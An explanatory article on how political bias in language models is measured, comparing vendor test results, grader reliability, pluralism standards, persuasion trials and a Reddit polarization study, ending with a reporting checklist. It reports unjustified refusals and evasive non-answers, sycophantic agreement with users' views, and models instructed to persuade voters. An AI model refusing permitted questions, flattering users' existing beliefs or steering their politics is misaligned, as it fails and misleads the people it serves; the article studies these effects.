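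A model can score as even-handed in Anthropic's test by writing two one-sided essays, one for each side. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 percent for even-handedness but acknowledged opposing views in only 46 percent of its responses. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 94 and 35 percent. The other even-handedness scores were 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4 Maverick. Anthropic tested GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt (instructions given to the model before a conversation) and the other models with one, which may have affected the ranking.

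OpenAI found little bias on neutral or slightly slanted questions and moderate bias on charged ones. Charged liberal questions had the largest effect. Its GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower for bias than earlier models. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes responses to nonpolitical requests, such as those for recipes or computer code. If one response in a hundred were political, up to 1 percent of political responses could still show bias.

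Anthropic reports refusal rates separately, at 3 percent for Sonnet 4.5, 5 percent for Opus 4.1 and 9 percent for Llama 4. OpenAI's grader combines unjustified refusals in an overall score with personal opinions, one-sided coverage, dismissing the user's view and escalating the user's language. A model that refused less but gave more opinions could keep the same overall score, so the separate scores for each kind of bias are more informative.

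Anthropic's grader, Sonnet 4.5, agreed with Opus 4.1 on 94 percent of the pairs for even-handedness and with GPT-5 on 92 percent, while human graders in a similar test agreed 85 percent of the time. Much of this agreement could be chance, because most pairs pass. If two graders each pass 90 percent of pairs, roughly the average score of the six models, 92 percent agreement corresponds to a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of only about 0.56.

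Sonnet 4.5's and GPT-5's grades differed most for Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair even when one response only called the issue complex instead of doing what the user had asked, while Sonnet 4.5 gave such pairs a failing grade. Llama 4's low score therefore depends partly on whether the grader counts a vague, neutral reply as fair treatment.

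OpenAI refined its grader using reference responses that its staff considered objective, but its post doesn't report how often the grader's scores matched those of people or another company's model. The grader was also one of the models being tested. Even the reference responses didn't get a perfect score of zero, so the scores are more useful for comparing models than as absolute measures of bias.

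Comparing model versions requires the same test as well as the same prompts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that older models' scores differ from those in earlier reports because the company updates its evaluations. It avoids this problem by presenting old and new models' results side by side. Without a system prompt, even-handedness rose from 94.9 percent for Mythos 5 to 98.3 percent for Mythos 5.1, and refusals fell from 5.1 to 2.1 percent.

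The margin of error for that 3.4-point gain depends on the design effect. The test has an average of nine pairs per topic. Assuming the score is the share of pairs that pass, the margin is about 1.4 points if all pairs are independent, 3.0 if results on the same topic have a correlation of 0.5, and 3.9 if the correlation is 0.9. The gain is probably real, especially since both models answered the same prompts, which usually makes a comparison more precise. But most of it came from requests for humorous stories and for persuasion, so it may be weak evidence of how the models answer ordinary political questions.

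### What should count as a pass

Even a precise score is useful only if people agree on what the model should do. Radharapu and colleagues relate their results to three goals that Sorensen and colleagues set out in 2024 for pluralistic alignment, the study of how AI systems can serve people who hold different values. A model can present the range of reasonable views (Overton pluralism), adopt a particular view on request (steerable pluralism), or give each answer as often as a given population does (distributional pluralism). Many evaluations instead reward a single stable answer.

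The case for a stable answer is strongest when a model applies a rule. Two people who post the same sentence should get the same moderation decision. Radharapu and colleagues add that developers may want a definite stance on some questions that divide people, such as whether drinking alcohol is legal, which depends on the country. The drawback is that somebody has to choose the answer, and every user then gets it. For example, a model that always supported legal euthanasia would be stable but would never express the opposing view.

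A fair survey of views leaves the choice to the user. Anthropic wants Claude to represent multiple perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, partly so that people can form their own judgments. But as Digital Trends points out, a chatbot still has to decide which arguments to include and whether presenting both sides is useful or misleading. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* includes "Were Adam and Eve real historical figures?" in its benchmark as a question with two valid answers, but acknowledges that people may dispute that classification. A survey of views also does little to help someone who needs a decision. And if the same model takes sides whenever it acts as a judge, its balanced answers may be what Radharapu and colleagues call "a facade of neutrality."

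Answering in proportion to public opinion preserves minority views, which researchers need when they simulate survey respondents. It works badly for advice. If a model supported legal euthanasia in 71 percent of runs and opposed it in 29 percent, two people who asked the same question would get opposite answers 41 percent of the time, and neither would know that their answer was chosen by chance. The developer would also have to choose which public to match, and the model would reproduce that public's prejudices and factual mistakes. Reporting the 71–29 split in a single answer avoids the randomness, but the model is then describing public opinion rather than answering in proportion to it.

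Many of Anthropic's paired prompts test how models adopt a view on request. Models that do this let users hear the best case for any position, but a model that is too willing to adopt its user's view may just tell people what they already believe.

No model can meet all these standards at once. One that always surveys both sides is stable and fair, but its answers don't reflect how public opinion is divided. Evaluators should therefore match the standard to the model's use: stability for moderation, a fair survey of views for general advice, and answers in proportion to public opinion for simulated populations. They should choose the standard before they see the results, because the same answers can pass one and fail another.

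Some uses need a more specific benchmark. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes a test in which chatbots recommended Danish parties to fictional voters, each with views taken from a real candidate's answers to a questionnaire. The chatbots placed themselves in the center or on the left, but the parties they recommended far more often than others included the left-wing Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the right-wing Liberal Alliance. A test of the models' own positions would have missed this pattern. An evaluator can also compare each recommendation with the party of the candidate whose answers were used.

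### What the answers do to people

A model's measured position may have little effect on the people who talk to it. In Aldahoul and colleagues' persuasion trial, 1,523 Americans each considered proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each topic, the researchers randomly assigned them to a three-minute conversation with a model or to no conversation, then asked whether they supported the proposal. In the researchers' tests, these models had been among the most liberal or most conservative on that topic. The researchers told some models to argue their side and others to stay on topic but otherwise behave naturally. In a separate group of conversations, they told the model to present both sides.

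Instructing the models to argue a side increased their persuasive effect by 10.6 percentage points. Both liberal and conservative arguments moved people in the intended direction. Without those instructions, the estimated effect was −0.2 points, and conversations that presented both sides had no detectable effect either.

The result for natural conversations rules out large effects better than small ones. Judging by how their odds ratios convert to percentage points, the researchers had planned to treat an effect of about 4 points as meaningful, and the upper end of their confidence interval is about 1.4 points. That is still within the 0.8 to 2.3 points they cite for campaign advertisements in recent American elections. They also measured opinions immediately after one short conversation, so the trial can't show what happens when people consult the same chatbot for months.

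The effect may have been weak partly because the models didn't express their measured positions very often. Only 50 percent of the natural conversations ended on the side the model had taken in the earlier tests, compared with 60 percent when the model was instructed to argue for that side. A strong position on a forced-choice questionnaire is therefore poor evidence of what the model will tell users.

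Other persuasion research has also used models instructed to persuade. The Spokesman-Review reports that in a study published in *Nature*, researchers told chatbots to win support for one of the two leading candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections. Such studies show how someone could use a model to persuade people, which is a different risk from the ordinary variation in its answers.

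Models could also push people apart by agreeing with each of them. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues looked for this on r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum, in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026). They analyzed 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 users. To estimate the effect of ChatGPT's launch on November 30, 2022, they compared how comments changed after that date with how they changed at the same time a year earlier. They scored each comment's political slant from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative) by comparing its phrases with those Democrats and Republicans used in Congress.

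After the launch, comments by liberal-leaning authors became more liberal and those by conservative-leaning authors more conservative, by about 0.003 each. This shift is tiny on a scale two units wide, but because most comments score close to zero, it was enough to move a typical partisan comment into the most extreme 30 percent on its side. Affective polarization, meaning hostility toward political opponents, decreased, with measures of hostility and toxicity falling slightly on both sides.

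The ideological shift was concentrated among less active authors. Their comments also became longer and more predictable, which is consistent with more of these authors using ChatGPT. Comments that looked machine-assisted leaned toward the position of the post they answered. This moderated replies to opponents and reinforced agreement with allies, with a stronger effect in replies to allies. Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to sycophancy, the tendency of models to affirm what a user says.

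The evidence that ChatGPT caused these changes is suggestive at best. The detector that Wang and colleagues used gave the average comment only a 28.6 percent probability of being human, even though nine of the twelve months in the sample came before ChatGPT existed. Those probabilities can't be right, though the detector may still rank comments usefully. The researchers found no similar shift when they moved the supposed launch date earlier, which makes a long-running trend less likely but doesn't rule out the effect of events after the launch, such as the criminal referral of Donald Trump in December 2022. The slant score could also have changed because people discussed different subjects. Wang and colleagues also point out that the data show what people posted, which may differ from what they believed.

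If sycophancy widens the gap between users, a test with neutral prompts will miss it, since those prompts contain no opinion for the model to agree with. OpenAI's charged questions are better suited to finding it because the grader checks for responses that escalate the user's language. Testing the effect on people would require an experiment that randomly assigns them to a model that agrees with them, one that gives everyone the same answer, or one that surveys both sides. The experiment would then measure the gap between political groups over several weeks.

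### A reporting checklist

A report on contested questions should include:

- the exact model version, test date, system prompt, temperature and reasoning setting;
- the standard for a pass, chosen in advance, and the human benchmark if the report claims amplification or compression;
- the number of questions, wordings per question and runs per wording, with a margin of error that allows for correlated answers;
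- the score for each wording as well as the average;
- refusals, balanced surveys and technical failures as separate rates;
- the judge model and its instructions, with its agreement with people and with a second judge, corrected for chance;
- for a claim that a new version has changed, results for both versions on the same prompts with the same judge;
- for a claim about influence on users, evidence from users, including whether the model had instructions to persuade them.
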